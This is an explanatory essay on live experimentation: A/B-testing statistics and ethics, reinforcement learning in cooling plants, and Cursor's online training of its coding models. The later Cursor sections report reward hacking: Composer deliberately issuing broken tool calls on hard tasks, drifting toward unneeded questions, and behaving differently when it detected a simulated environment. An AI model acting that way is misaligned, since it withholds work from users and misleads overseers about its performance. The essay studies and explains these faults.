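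If the team fixes the number of looks in advance, it can compensate with a stricter threshold. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists several schemes that keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% over five looks. Pocock's requires a p-value below 1.58% at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold starts at 0.0005% and relaxes to 4.17% by the last look. Pocock's scheme is better at stopping a harmful experiment early, while O'Brien and Fleming's loses less statistical power at the end.

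Web teams usually want to check results whenever they like, and some modern sequential tests allow this. Such a test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the two versions differ, at odds that are fair if they don't. If the versions don't differ, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, and the chance of it ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. A team can therefore stop and declare a difference as soon as the wealth reaches $20, and the false-alarm rate will be at most 5%.

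In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and Pekelis (2015) developed tests with this guarantee for websites. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method that Adobe built into its testing service. In simulated survey experiments with no real effect, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the false positive rate of the sequential tests stayed below 5% across all 241 checks. However, sequential tests usually need more data than a test with a single planned check.

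Although a missed fault harms users, Lindon and colleagues still want a firm limit on false alarms from guardrails, because each one slows down releases and may need a person to investigate it. Engineers who get too many may also start to ignore them.

### The bug that raised revenue

A statistically sound experiment can still mislead a team that measures the wrong thing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more ads, which were now more useful than the other results. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and for revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success.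 An automatic rule that kept any change that raised these numbers would have kept the bug.

To find a better measure, the team broke the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Total queries depend on the number of users, the sessions per user and the queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of the experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't measure success. Queries per session are ambiguous, because a fall may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. The team chose sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often. For example, a person might normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each. If worse results lead to 9.5 sessions with 2.4 queries each, total queries rise from 20 to 22.8, but the number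 of sessions correctly shows a decline.

The new measure's margin of error hardly shrinks when a test runs longer, so the team needs more users each day to narrow it. The measure can also mislead, because someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session.

Large jumps in revenue are sometimes real. When Bing tried a new layout for ad titles, an alert for suspiciously high revenue went off within hours. Such alerts usually result from a bug, such as charging advertisers twice. But according to Kohavi's book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, repeated tests confirmed the 12% gain in revenue, and key measures of user experience did not fall significantly.

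### Effects on other users and later months

An A/B test assumes that the version one person sees does not affect anyone else. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) lists many services where this assumption fails, including social networks, video calls, shared documents and marketplaces.

A hypothetical ride-hailing company has 100 free cars. Sixty people in the treatment group and 60 in the control group request one, and each group gets 50 rides. The company then offers the treatment group a discount, which raises that group's requests to 90. If the cars go to customers at random, the treatment group now gets 60 rides and the control group 40. Comparing the groups suggests that the discount increases rides by 50%, but the total is still 100 because the treatment group's extra rides used cars that would otherwise have gone to the control group.

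Interference can also hide harm. If the new version crashes a server that both groups use, both suffer equally and the comparison shows no difference. A team can reduce interference by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same version. It can also switch an entire market back and forth between versions, as Lyft did with its driver-matching system.

Delayed effects are harder to deal with. People may click on a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, or need time to get used to a new menu. But Kohavi and colleagues found that most apparent trends in the first few days were noise. Even if a change does nothing, its measured effect on the first day has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for a three-week test. As data accumulate, the estimate tends to move back towards zero. If it started out negative, a hopeful team may conclude that users are warming to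 the feature.

Some delayed effects are real. Pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue at first, and Amazon kept them for months until staff could show that the ads were hurting customer satisfaction and revenue. At Bing, the effects of one 47-day experiment took about three weeks to fade after it ended. In another experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and although the software was rolled back, their behaviour had still not fully recovered after three months. Bing's experimenters can reshuffle users before the next experiment so that any lasting effects fall equally on both groups, but this doesn't reverse the effects on the users themselves.

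### Facebook and consent

In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread between users. It omitted some posts with positive words from one group's feeds and some posts with negative words from another's. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The differences were at most about one word in a thousand.

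Many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell's ethics board decided the project did not need its review, because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had worked only with the results. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, so nobody outside the company had to approve the experiment.

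The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published a statement of concern about informed consent and participants' chance to opt out, but did not retract the paper. Facebook apologised for communicating badly. In October 2014 it announced closer review of research on sensitive subjects, a review panel made up of its own staff, and training for its researchers.

Kohavi and Longbotham argue that if a company could release a change to everyone without an experiment, it should be free to test the change first. A release without a control group is also an experiment, but a poorly designed one. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and an ordinary update might have hidden as many happy posts as the experiment did, without anyone measuring the effect.

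This is a good defence of testing a font colour or a ranking method that the company believes is better. It is much weaker for the Facebook study, whose researchers removed positive posts to see whether people's moods would suffer, because it's hard to imagine Facebook making that change for everyone as an improvement. The answer to the question also depends on the company's own standards, so a company with low standards can justify a harmful experiment. Kohavi and Longbotham suggest also asking whether news coverage of the experiment would cause a public relations problem, but that measures embarrassment to the company rather than harm to users.

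They do treat any change that harms or deceives users as potentially unethical, and mention the Facebook study as one that many people condemned. Their other example is the dating site OkCupid, which told some poorly matched users that they were a good match. The small average effect in the Facebook study doesn't rule out harm, because an average over hundreds of thousands of people could hide a serious effect on a few who were already depressed.

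### Testing language models on live users

In 2019, Xia and colleagues listed AI that learns from its users as one reason companies can't fully test software in-house. Developers of language models, including Cursor and OpenAI, now also run live A/B tests of new models. Before such a test, a developer can run the new model in shadow mode, where it receives copies of live requests but users see only the old model's replies. This works well for answering questions but is less useful for an agent, which can't actually change a booking, for example, and so never has to respond to the results.

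If both groups share a model that keeps learning from their feedback during the test, the control group no longer stays on the old version. Some systems also send more users to whichever version is doing better. The expected split then depends on the results so far, and *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that this makes it much harder to check for a sample ratio mismatch.

Tests like this also take too long to run on every checkpoint, since a two-week test would span 168 training rounds of two hours each. The developer can instead keep a holdout group on a frozen checkpoint and compare it with the learning system as a whole. That would show whether learning helps on average, but it could easily miss a single bad update. If one checkpoint doubled the rate of serious errors for two hours, the two-week average would rise by only 0.6%.

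## Reinforcement learning in working cooling plants

Everyone in a building depends on the same cooling plant, so engineers can't try a risky change on 1% of users, as a website can. Since 2018, they have still let learning systems control several working plants. Most use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for data-centre cooling. Operators learned some useful habits from it, such as sharing the load among more machines, but applying its advice took too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a new version that changed the settings itself.

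Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the action predicted to use the least energy while staying within the operators' limits. It ignored actions whose results it could not predict with confidence. A separate controller at the data centre then checked the action against its own limits before carrying it out. This second check can help when a software fault turns a safe choice into an unsafe instruction, but it can't catch a danger that neither set of limits covers.

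If the AI system broke a limit, the plant automatically returned to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also switch back to the old rules at any time. Google restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range later.

Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Because the baseline comes from an earlier period, other changes at the data centres could account for part of the gain.

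*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed RL, because it may have been a form of predictive control. But in later work on commercial buildings, the DeepMind team described its own RL algorithm as similar to Google's.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of that later system, BCOOLER, at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane Technologies, a building controls supplier. Both sites already had a controller that followed rules written by engineers.

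BCOOLER could change 12 settings, including the water temperature at each chiller and the number of pumps running. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use in each five-minute period. The team and the building managers agreed on 59 limits for its actions and 24 for sensor readings. BCOOLER could meet the action limits by never issuing a forbidden setting, but it had to predict the sensor readings, which it couldn't fully control because they also depend on things like the weather.

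For each decision, BCOOLER considered up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, which started from different random weights, predicted the results of each one. For an upper limit on a reading, BCOOLER kept a combination only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the networks predict 44.2 °F on average. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.5 °F, adding it to the average gives 44.7 °F, and the combination passes. If the predictions vary more, with a standard deviation of 1 °F, the total is 45.2 °F and BCOOLER discards the combination.

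In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5%, it explored by favouring combinations with more uncertain predictions. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 of these experiments a day, all of which had to pass the same filter. The team retrained the networks on the new data every day.

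The engineers left slow decisions to fixed rules. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours, so turning one off required knowing whether the others could provide enough cooling for that long. Hand-written rules therefore set how many chillers ran. The team also did not let BCOOLER change the order in which chillers were used, because the effects took weeks to appear. The learned part of the system only had to account for the next 15 minutes.

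The old controller remained as a fallback, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. People on either side could also end AI control if its recommendations worried them. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. This made the learning system easier to stop than to restart, which seems appropriate.

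To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old controller for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on every day of the week over two weeks. The team ignored the first two hours after each handover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex, and it kept sensor readings within their limits about as often. These results are better evidence than Google's before-and-after figures. Engineers had tuned the old controllers before the trials, so the savings over an untuned plant might be larger. But the trials took place as the seasons changed, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, so it might save less over a full year in a hot climate.

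### What the logs and limits left out

The old controllers had produced far more data than BCOOLER, but much of it was useless for learning because the controllers followed fixed rules that hardly varied many of the settings. Networks trained on these logs predicted energy use quite accurately from the weather and the load but made no use of the settings. Box described this problem with happenstance data, and it is serious for a program that has to choose settings. Luo and colleagues got better results by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which included its experiments.

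They also stopped relying on prediction error to judge a new model. With the help of cooling engineers, they wrote down a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce, such as how energy use changes when a second chiller runs at low load. They then changed one input setting at a time and compared the model's predictions with the expected effect. They decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average score on these tests.

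The list of limits needed revision too. Building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every such situation in advance. Some limits conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others prohibited BCOOLER from taking actions that the old controller was already taking. The team worked with Trane to relax those limits. This was sensible when the old controller had shown that an action was harmless, but it also meant that people were changing the safeguards during the experiment.

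Whether one of BCOOLER's apparent successes was real depends on which sensors were accurate. At times the temperature reading in the main supply pipe had a limit of 45 °F, but sensors in the chillers read 2 degrees higher than the main sensor. BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and it was if the main sensor was accurate. If the chillers' sensors were accurate instead, the water was 2 degrees too warm and BCOOLER had learned to exploit a faulty sensor.

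The team chose to filter out actions rather than penalize broken limits in the reward, because it was hard to decide how large each penalty should be. Later work supports that choice. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions before they take effect reduced overheating far more than penalties did.

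### Learning away from the plant

Several later projects avoided exploring on live equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that online RL could overheat a data centre or disrupt its services. Meta instead trained its system in a physical simulation, which could also include conditions missing from the records. In a pilot that began in 2021, the system directly controlled only the air supply. It reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta began extending it to other existing data centres.

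In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a controller on the logs of a commercial data centre in China because they considered accurate simulators too expensive and difficult to build. The logs lacked variety, so they built physical knowledge into the model, such as which cooling units affect which sensors, and penalised actions that differed too much from those in the logs.

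The data centre's operator let the system control 4 of a room's 11 cooling units at first, then 6, then all of them. Over 2,000 hours of tests in 2024, it broke no temperature or operating limits and improved the units' energy efficiency by 14% to 21%. That saving equals about 1% of the electricity the servers used. This figure excludes the plant that chills the water, and the system tended to save fan power by letting in slightly more cold water, so the net saving was probably a little smaller. The comparison was also weaker than BCOOLER's, because the researchers matched periods with similar server loads, some months apart.

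*LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated liquid-cooling tasks, comes with a plan for moving an agent from simulation to a real plant. The agent must first pass tests with real hardware. It then runs in shadow mode alongside the existing controller and finally takes over in phases.

Learning on live plants has continued. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management* describes A/B tests in working AI data centres, including some run by the cloud company CoreWeave. When computing loads rose suddenly, Phaidra's agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with a well-tuned conventional controller. CoreWeave is now extending the agent to the rest of its liquid-cooled equipment. Phaidra also describes an agent that trained in simulation and then kept learning from the live system without human intervention.

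### SafeOpt and the safe set

BCOOLER's filter works only if its predictions are good, and nobody had proved they would be. In 2015 Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, an algorithm with a proof that, under certain assumptions, every setting it tries will probably be safe. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next trial.

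SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that people already know is safe. It also needs a threshold *h* that the safety quantity must not fall below, and a limit *L* on how fast that quantity can change as the setting changes. Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. For each setting *x*, the model gives a range that should contain the true value. If ℓ(*x*) is the bottom of that range, SafeOpt treats a new setting *x*′ as safe when

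ℓ(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

Suppose a data centre operator wants to save energy by using warmer cooling water. The hottest server must stay at least 2 °C below its temperature limit, and each 1 °C increase in water temperature reduces this margin by at most 1.5 °C. The water starts at 6 °C.

| Water temperature tested (°C) | Lower bound on the server's margin (°C) | Warmest water now known to be safe (°C) |
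|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 9.4 |

The steps get shorter as the plant approaches the danger. SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings that might enlarge the safe set, then tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain, so it doesn't always test the edge of the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes an early application, in which SafeOpt tuned the controller of a real four-rotor drone, starting from one that was known to fly safely.

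*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that such methods can find only the best setting they can reach from the safe start. They will miss a better one that lies beyond a dangerous region, much as EVOP's small steps can leave a plant at a local optimum.

### When the safety proof fails

The proof requires a model whose ranges really do contain the truth. SafeOpt's ranges have the form

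estimate ± β × standard deviation

The correct β depends partly on the RKHS norm, which measures how large and irregular the unknown function is. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to work out a limit on this norm from what engineers usually know about a machine. In practice, programmers have simply set β to 2, 3 or 4.

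Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial functions in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). They set β to 2 and created 10,000 noisy data sets for each of 100 functions. On average, the true function left the supposed range at one or more points in 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with a correct value for *L*, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs.

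We can't estimate from one artificial function how often problems would occur in a real plant. An engineer also can't find a good β by trial and error, because each error may cause an accident. BCOOLER used a margin of only one standard deviation, which was more acceptable there because the building managers tolerated small violations and the old controller was ready to take over.

Fiedler and colleagues proposed a version called LoSBO that uses *L* and a limit on measurement error for safety, instead of the RKHS norm. If a sensor shows a margin of 5.5 degrees and can't be wrong by more than 0.5 degrees, the true margin is at least 5 degrees. LoSBO still uses the statistical model to help choose which safe setting to try, but not to determine which settings are safe. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applied this approach to a real car-control problem.

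Engineers can at least understand *L* as a maximum rate of change, but they may still get it wrong. In the water example, suppose each extra degree can reduce the margin by as much as 4 degrees, not the assumed 1.5. Going from 6 °C to 8 °C, a step the algorithm classifies as safe, could then turn a 5-degree margin into 3 degrees of overheating. Estimating *L* from experiments doesn't solve the problem, because those experiments also have to be safe. A chiller's physics gives engineers some basis for guessing *L*, but such a basis is harder to find for a language model.

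*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) raises a similar objection to LoSBO, because the limit on sensor error is often unknown too. Its algorithm estimates the RKHS norm from data as it runs and is proven safe under different assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the guarantees to several kinds of measurement noise. This method and the one in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still need a safe starting point.

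*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most safe RL methods fix their limits at the design stage and assume they will remain valid after deployment. At BCOOLER's sites, chillers became less efficient as dirt built up in them, and sensor readings jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. Changes like these could make a safety margin measured in spring wrong by August.

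### Conservative bandits and a budget for mistakes

Some mistakes are acceptable as long as there aren't too many. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new web pages without losing more than 10% of its revenue at any time. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns the reward only for the option it chose. A conservative bandit must also keep its total reward close to what the usual option, or baseline, would have earned.

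If the baseline earns an average of μ₀ per round and the company will accept a loss of a fraction α, the rule after every round *t* is

total expected reward ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × *t*

Suppose the baseline earns 1 unit per round and α is 5%. The program must average at least 0.95 units per round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to its budget. After 200 baseline rounds, the budget is 10 units. If a new option might earn nothing, each trial could reduce the budget by up to 0.95. The program can run ten trials, because after those 210 rounds it would have at least 200 units and need 199.5. An eleventh trial could leave it with 200 units when it needed 200.45, so it must return to the baseline first.

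The program can stop assuming the worst about an option once it has enough data on it. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a range of plausible rewards for each option. It picks the option with the highest plausible reward, then uses the low ends of the ranges to check whether the budget covers the possible loss. If not, it uses the baseline. Once the low end of an option's range is above 0.95, using that option adds to the budget, even if it is slightly worse than the baseline.

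This caution slows learning. The extra loss compared with an unrestricted learner grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, so halving the permitted loss about doubles the extra loss. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

The guarantee covers total reward, so it permits some very bad rounds. In a cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes, 200 baseline rounds take nearly 17 hours. The rule would then allow ten rounds of zero reward, or 50 minutes without useful cooling, which might ruin the servers. A conservative bandit is therefore suited to losses that later gains can offset. If the plant must never cross a limit, SafeOpt is a better fit.

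The calculation also assumes that a round's reward can't be negative. If a failed trial could do damage worth 20 units, it would use up 20.95 units of the budget, and the program would need 419 baseline rounds to build up enough budget for a single attempt. If nobody had anticipated the damage, the program would have gone ahead with the trial after 19 rounds.

Bad luck can also put the company over budget, because Wu and colleagues' rule covers expected rewards rather than the rewards the program actually receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives a stricter version that covers the actual rewards.

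Actions with lasting effects are harder to handle. In a bandit problem, the program can return to the baseline and immediately earn the baseline's usual reward. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this is no longer true when earlier actions have changed the state of the system, and that no learner can guarantee it will never do worse than the baseline. When BCOOLER handed back control, for example, the old controller's rules applied at once, but the plant needed time to return to its usual state because it started with the water temperatures and running machines that BCOOLER had left.

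## Cursor's coding models, retrained every few hours on user responses

BCOOLER's reward came from an energy meter, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has to infer its reward from what programmers do after its models suggest or change code. It has described this kind of online learning for two models. Tab suggests the next edit while someone types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks.

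### When Tab should show nothing

Tab makes a prediction whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains that wrong suggestions distract programmers and that a smarter model can only partly solve this, because the code often doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases, it is best for Tab to suggest nothing.

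One solution is a separate filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, the rival assistant GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions. This uses what the model has learned about code, but a filter is easier to adjust because an engineer can change its threshold without retraining the model.

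Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, which is better than the zero earned by showing nothing, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Rewards of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one set the threshold at any other value *t*.

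Setting the threshold at 25% means judging that one accepted suggestion makes up for the time people spend on three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code and suggest more there. It is still a proxy outcome, because a programmer may accept a flawed suggestion when correcting it is quicker than typing the line from scratch.

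### Why every checkpoint needs new data

To raise the average reward, the training system has to know which way to change the weights. A result called the policy gradient theorem gives the direction:

gradient of the average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π)

Here π is the probability that the model gave to the action it took, and a gradient is the direction of steepest increase. Cursor can calculate everything on the right-hand side without building a model of the programmer, because the reward depends on whether the user pressed Tab and the probability comes from the model.

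Suppose that in one kind of situation, Tab shows a suggestion with probability *q* and otherwise shows nothing. If one adjustable number controls *q* through the usual S-shaped curve, the formula gives *q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − 0.25). When *q* is 50%, the result is about +0.04 if *p* is 40%, so training makes the suggestion more common, and about −0.04 if *p* is 10%, so training makes it rarer.

When *q* is only 1%, the same 40% chance of acceptance has about a twenty-fifth of the effect. Once Tab has nearly stopped making a suggestion, it collects hardly any evidence that programmers now want that suggestion. Passive managers of a salmon river have the same problem if they never let more fish spawn.

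Single responses are also very noisy. If programmers accept 30% of some type of suggestion, its average reward is 0.05, but the standard deviation is 0.46. It takes about 760 of these suggestions to put the average three standard errors above zero. This is feasible because Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours.

The theorem holds only if the actions came from the current weights. Suppose the old checkpoint offered completion A 90% of the time and completion B 10%, and an update reverses those odds. Cursor could still use 1,000 old records by weighting each B by nine and each A by one ninth. But the estimate would then depend almost entirely on the 100 reactions to B, and the old records would be only about as informative as 123 new ones. Further updates would make the old records even less useful.

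That is why Tab's rounds last only 1.5 to 2 hours, and why users receive a changed model before anyone knows how they will react to it.

### Tab's results and a partial replication

The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 instead of 100, accept about 25 and reject about 54 instead of 75. The reward was supposed to produce this result. Jackson and colleagues don't give a margin of error or explain how they compared the models, and an acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the accepted code was better.

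The developers of RLinf, a reinforcement-learning framework, tried to reproduce the method a month later. Their *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified plug-in for an open-source coding assistant. The plug-in reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or waits more than 10 seconds. But the team didn't have enough users, so an LLM graded the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead.

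The team trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 3,000 Python examples and tested it on another 1,000. Its average grade rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above the 6.5 of a model from the same family that was about 20 times larger. This supports the claim that a model can learn from one graded reply per request. It is much weaker evidence that the code improved, because the same LLM supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so the model may partly have learned to write what that LLM grades highly. The experiment did not measure how real programmers respond to a model that keeps changing.

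### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor's Composer model searches a project, edits files and runs commands before it reports back to the user. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, explains that the company added training on live use because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, which engineers can copy quite closely.

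The simulation can also change the model's behaviour. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said the model sometimes detected that it was in a fake environment and tried tricks there that it didn't use in production.

In each live round, the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (pieces of words) from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards. The training system then uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through several test suites and deploys it if the results show no significant decline. The round takes about five hours, so users can get a new Composer four or five times a day.

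One of those suites is CursorBench, a set of tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The requests are also shorter and vaguer than those in public tests. CursorBench is therefore a demanding test of ability, but Cursor's engineers aren't typical of its customers, and a fixed set of tasks can't reproduce a customer's reaction.

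In the podcast, Cassano and Fireworks AI's Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company runs the models for Cursor, discuss why live training can't replace simulated training. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. A success is worth learning from if 5% of the attempts succeed, but unremarkable if 90% do. A live user sees one attempt, so it is hard to tell whether a success reflects good work or an easy task. A failed live attempt also spoils someone's work, whereas a failed simulation wastes only some computing time. If the model is bad, people stop using it and provide no feedback. Cursor therefore uses live training to refine a model that already works well.

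### What the A/B tests measured

Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 through Auto, a setting in which the editor picks the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

A comparison on real users is much better evidence than a rising training score. But Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error, so readers can't judge how precise the figures are.

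The test also can't show that each update helped. If the 2.28% gain came from 20 equal updates, each would have added about 0.11%, and measuring one alone would take about 400 times as many users as measuring the total gain. The test suites are the only published check on each update before users get it.

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor judges quality when it tests changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Cursor measures what share of the code the agent wrote is still in the project after fixed periods. It also has an LLM read the user's next message, because a request for the next feature suggests that the agent did its job, while a pasted error report suggests that it didn't.

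These measures closely resemble those in the first two rows of the table. Cursor hasn't published Composer's full reward, but says the reward comes from user responses and partly from edits. If the reward and the measure of success overlap, the A/B test shows that training raised what it was designed to raise. Showing that users ended up with better programs would take a separate measure, such as the number of bugs found a month later.

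### Broken tool calls

Composer uses a tool, for example to open a file, by writing a command in a set format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the command was invalid. This seems sensible, because an invalid command is weak evidence of whether the model can program, but it also let Composer avoid a bad reward by writing an invalid command.

Suppose a completed task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and a broken call ends the task. If a real attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. We can treat a discarded example as 0 because it counts as neither good nor bad.

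| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

When the chance of success is below 50%, the broken call has the better expected result. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to produce broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

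A model can learn to make broken tool calls even if the system discards every example that contains one. On hard tasks, most real attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, so other actions, including broken calls, become more likely. Training never directly makes broken calls less likely, so over many rounds they can become the model's most common response to these tasks.

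Discarding examples can also make the training results look better. For example, Composer might succeed on 90% of 100 easy tasks and 20% of 100 hard ones, with a reward of 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If it tries them all, it completes 110 tasks and earns an average reward of 0.1. If it breaks the tool call on every hard task, those examples are discarded, and the average reward rises to 0.8 even though it completes only 90 tasks. Counting the discarded examples would reveal the problem, as in the MSN carousel test.

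Cursor fixed the fault by including broken calls as negative examples. In the table, this change makes a real attempt better than a broken call whenever the attempt has any chance of success.

### Too many questions

The second fault was that training favoured asking a question whenever an edit was risky, because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is often useful, and a good programmer checks what the customer wants before acting on an ambiguous request.

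By the same arithmetic, if a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0, asking is better whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%. Tab was designed to earn 0 for doing nothing, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question has lost time and still doesn't have the change.

Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk of the reward meant the incentive never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of edits, but they don't describe the new formula. One simple option would be a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.2, Composer would do better to ask only when the chance of a good edit was below 40%. If the penalty were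 too high, Composer would start making unwanted edits, which Cursor also tries to prevent.

Cursor's other tests might not have caught this. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes one that checks whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that had almost stopped editing would do very well on it. CursorBench's tasks require code, so it should expose a complete collapse in editing, but a small decline at each update might not count as a significant regression.

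### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit faults anywhere in the system that collects and scores user responses. But they think it is also harder to get away with than in a simulation, where cheating just earns a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report".

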